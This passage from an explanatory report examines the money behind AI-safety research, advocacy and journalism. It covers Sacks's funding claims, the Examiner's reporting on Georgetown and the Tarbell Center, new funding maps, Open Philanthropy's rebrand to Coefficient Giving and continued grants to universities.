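In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the independent funding maps to support a larger claim. He argued on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had taught them to, and he pointed to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research. Eva Roytburg (2025) covered the post for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

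Weiss-Blatt had put the donors' giving at more than $1 billion, which Sacks called "propaganda money". That label would also cover a Berkeley postdoctoral researcher's salary and a CSET report on robotics patents.

Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz spent there, so the poll doesn't establish what caused the gap. Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion of AI worsened as the money arrived, or that people stayed more optimistic about AI in similar countries where the donors spent little.

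Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation believed technology had "drastically improved human well-being". The spokesperson said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the billion-dollar estimate.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, objected to the idea that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map formed one coordinated operation. The map includes hundreds of groups, from university laboratories to blogs, and he thought the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested. Groups can share a donor without coordinating. The map added nothing to what the grant records already showed about the university laboratories.

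Adelstein also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. A Washington Post report from April 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. The foundation has some interest in a result that shows the need for more campaigning. Still, the finding suggests that if the donors had been trying to frighten the public about extinction, they had had little success.

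In the same report, the Post's account differed from its 2023 article on Stanford. The earlier article described "nearly half a billion dollars" from Open Philanthropy, while the new one described "hundreds of millions" from wealthy donors over a decade. The Post still said the money fed a pipeline of talent into laboratories, academia and government. It gave no new figures on universities and turned instead to online video, including an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The most similar condition among the university grants is in the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship, which pays only for work on existential safety.

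By then Sacks had left the White House and started a political fundraising committee of his own to influence AI policy.

### The Examiner goes back to Georgetown

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, did more original reporting on these donors than anyone else who took up the subject later. Its 2025 article on Horizon repeated Politico's figure for the first grant and a quotation that Tim Stretton had given Politico two years earlier. But it also reported that a Horizon co-founder and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. The fellowship has therefore drawn staff from the Georgetown centre as well as placing fellows there, but these career links don't show whether the money changed the centre's research.

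The article of 17 April 2026 on Benjamin Buchanan contains government records of the salary Georgetown paid him during his time at the White House, the clearest new evidence about a university. The article's $97 million figure for CSET was old, and so was its accusation of a conflict of interest. For the accusation, the Washington Examiner quoted Senator Cruz's "reasonable concerns", which he had taken from Politico. A reader could easily count Politico, Cruz and the Examiner as three independent sources, when the last two were repeating the first.

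In November 2026, Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money*, a partisan article about a podcast on which Buchanan had appeared, was still citing CSET's $55 million and $38.9 million grants to tie him to Moskovitz. Both figures match the records. The article also quoted one of the podcast's hosts calling Buchanan an adviser to Anthropic, a connection that began after he left government.

### Who pays the reporters?

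In late 2025 the Washington Examiner also covered the funding of journalism, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The article looked at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters it places at Bloomberg, *Time*, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets. The center's donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund run by effective altruists. Its fellowship grew from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

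The Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It didn't give counts or compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Its examples also fit poorly with its argument, because they include stories on deepfakes, biased models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm and the energy use of data centres. Those are mostly the present-day harms that Gebru and other critics accuse effective altruists of neglecting, not the extinction risks that the donors may have wanted covered.

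Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy and that the centre kept its editorial independence from donors. The Examiner found one case of proper disclosure. When NBC's fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell.

Tarbell has become a large recipient. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied $23.1 million, or 89%. By comparison, the 17 university grants outside Georgetown that can be added up from Open Philanthropy's records through 2024 total $25.8 million, though that list is incomplete.

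Tarbell plans to spend $10 million on AI reporting by the end of 2027, according to Tani (2026), *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, in Semafor. The first grants went to NPR, the American public broadcaster, with $480,000 for a podcast and $250,000 for another reporting project, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

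This complicates any future investigation of the subject. An outlet whose AI reporter's salary comes from Coefficient Giving has a reason to go easy on Coefficient Giving's grants to universities, even if nobody there acts on it. Readers would have to rely on a disclosure like NBC's. The problem doesn't obviously affect the 2023 articles. The Post, Politico and Wired are not on the Examiner's list of host newsrooms or the one in Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship*, though both lists are partial. Tarbell itself publishes Transformer, which ran researchers' complaints about how safety money influences their field. AI companies also pay news organisations. The Post noted in its April 2026 report that it had a content partnership with OpenAI.

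*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, calculated that Tarbell's reporting grants averaged more than $7,600 an article and treated this as the price of alarming stories. A grant can also pay for travel, documents and weeks of a freelance reporter's time, so the average doesn't show how much reporters earned. The newsletter also said that fellows spend up to two years in newsrooms, but Tarbell's current programme lasts one year, including nine months in a newsroom.

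### The maps move on to evaluators and campaigners

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, posted a new funding map on X. He argued that the value of Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic helped pay for METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and for Tarbell, whose coverage he said kept up the fear of AI. The post drew nearly five million views. Protos described his claims in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but warned that it had not checked them.

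According to the Protos article, Forbes put the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz had moved to charity at up to 0.8% of the company. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". But a 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If the foundation's shares are worth that much, its own conflict of interest is far larger than it was when he made the transfer. Universities that take its money for policy research would have reason to disclose this.

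That autumn the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published its own investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which traced the careers and donors of people behind calls to slow AI development. It covered campaign groups and political committees, not the grants to Stanford. It wrongly described the Future of Life Institute as founded and led by Jaan Tallinn, who was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark is its president.

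### What Open Philanthropy said and changed

On 14 November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled the Georgetown grants, posted a response to what he called misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, written mainly for effective altruists (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He also complained that coverage "in policy media" concentrated on AI, when Open Philanthropy had given far more to global health.

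He responded to the press's central argument by writing that grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. He added that some regularly proposed rules that almost all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose, which counts against the theory that the network existed to protect Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamentals, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. He did not list them, so outsiders cannot check the number, but Paul Edwards at Stanford would be one.

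Muehlhauser also conceded that most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and to basic research, because the size of the risk was so uncertain. That makes the Post's word "pipeline" fairer than it had seemed from Aaron Gertler's figure of less than 5% for student activities.

In the comments, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was probably the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy and that his team recommended such projects to other donors. In this case a donor's politics affected which projects it would fund, though the exclusion covered advocacy and not university research. One commenter guessed that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

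The change that most affected campuses came in July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a small organisation that trains and supports student organisers. Open Philanthropy said it liked to move small grant programmes to other organisations when it could, as it had already done with effective altruism groups, and that Kairos now had the staff and track record to take this one on. Kairos said a smaller organisation could be more flexible and give organisers more tailored help. Its new Pathfinder Fellowship replaced both Open Philanthropy's scheme and one of its own.

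Open Philanthropy continued to fund the field. Its *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship, intended to improve what the funder calls "the talent pipeline" for AI safety. Money once recorded under organisers and their universities can now appear under Kairos, so a reporter repeating Tiku's work would also need Kairos's records.

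Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, eight days after Fortune's article on Sacks, but it had begun reconsidering its image long before the article. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that they had made a fresh look at the organisation's public presentation a priority on joining in the summer of 2024. The stated reason for the new name was that it better described a funder and adviser working with many donors. Muehlhauser and the commenter had disagreed on that point a year earlier.

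The reorganisation will change future funding maps more than the new name will. Coefficient Giving split its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme between a fund for AI and a fund for catastrophic risks in general, though the same team continues the same work. Weiss-Blatt had counted the whole programme as AI money, and the placement of some of its work in the AI fund partly supports her decision. Anyone who sorts grants by label will now count only part of that work as AI funding, so totals from before and after the change won't be comparable.

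Changes in disclosure have been mixed. In a November newsletter sent under its old name, Open Philanthropy said it would write to readers monthly instead of quarterly because it had more news to share. But fewer recipients are named and there are no new grant summaries, so readers can learn less about any one grant than before. Manifund's database, which combines grants from many funders, partly makes up for this, but it depends on what the funders publish.

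### The universities

There is no sign that any university changed its rules on gifts because of the reporting. Neither the Post nor Politico had accused a university of breaking its own rules or hiding a grant, and CSET had announced its largest grants itself.

The grants continued too. In December 2024, 17 months after the Post's article, Open Philanthropy recommended the $885,000 for the University of Texas at Austin. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the entry, Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox lead the work. Larger grants to Oxford and MIT followed.

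Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), published by Pirate Wires, which is critical of the movement, estimated that stock market listings by the leading AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. It noted that wealthy Americans have often given to higher education and predicted that the new donors would turn to Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors. Universities would then apply to the same few organisations for much more money.
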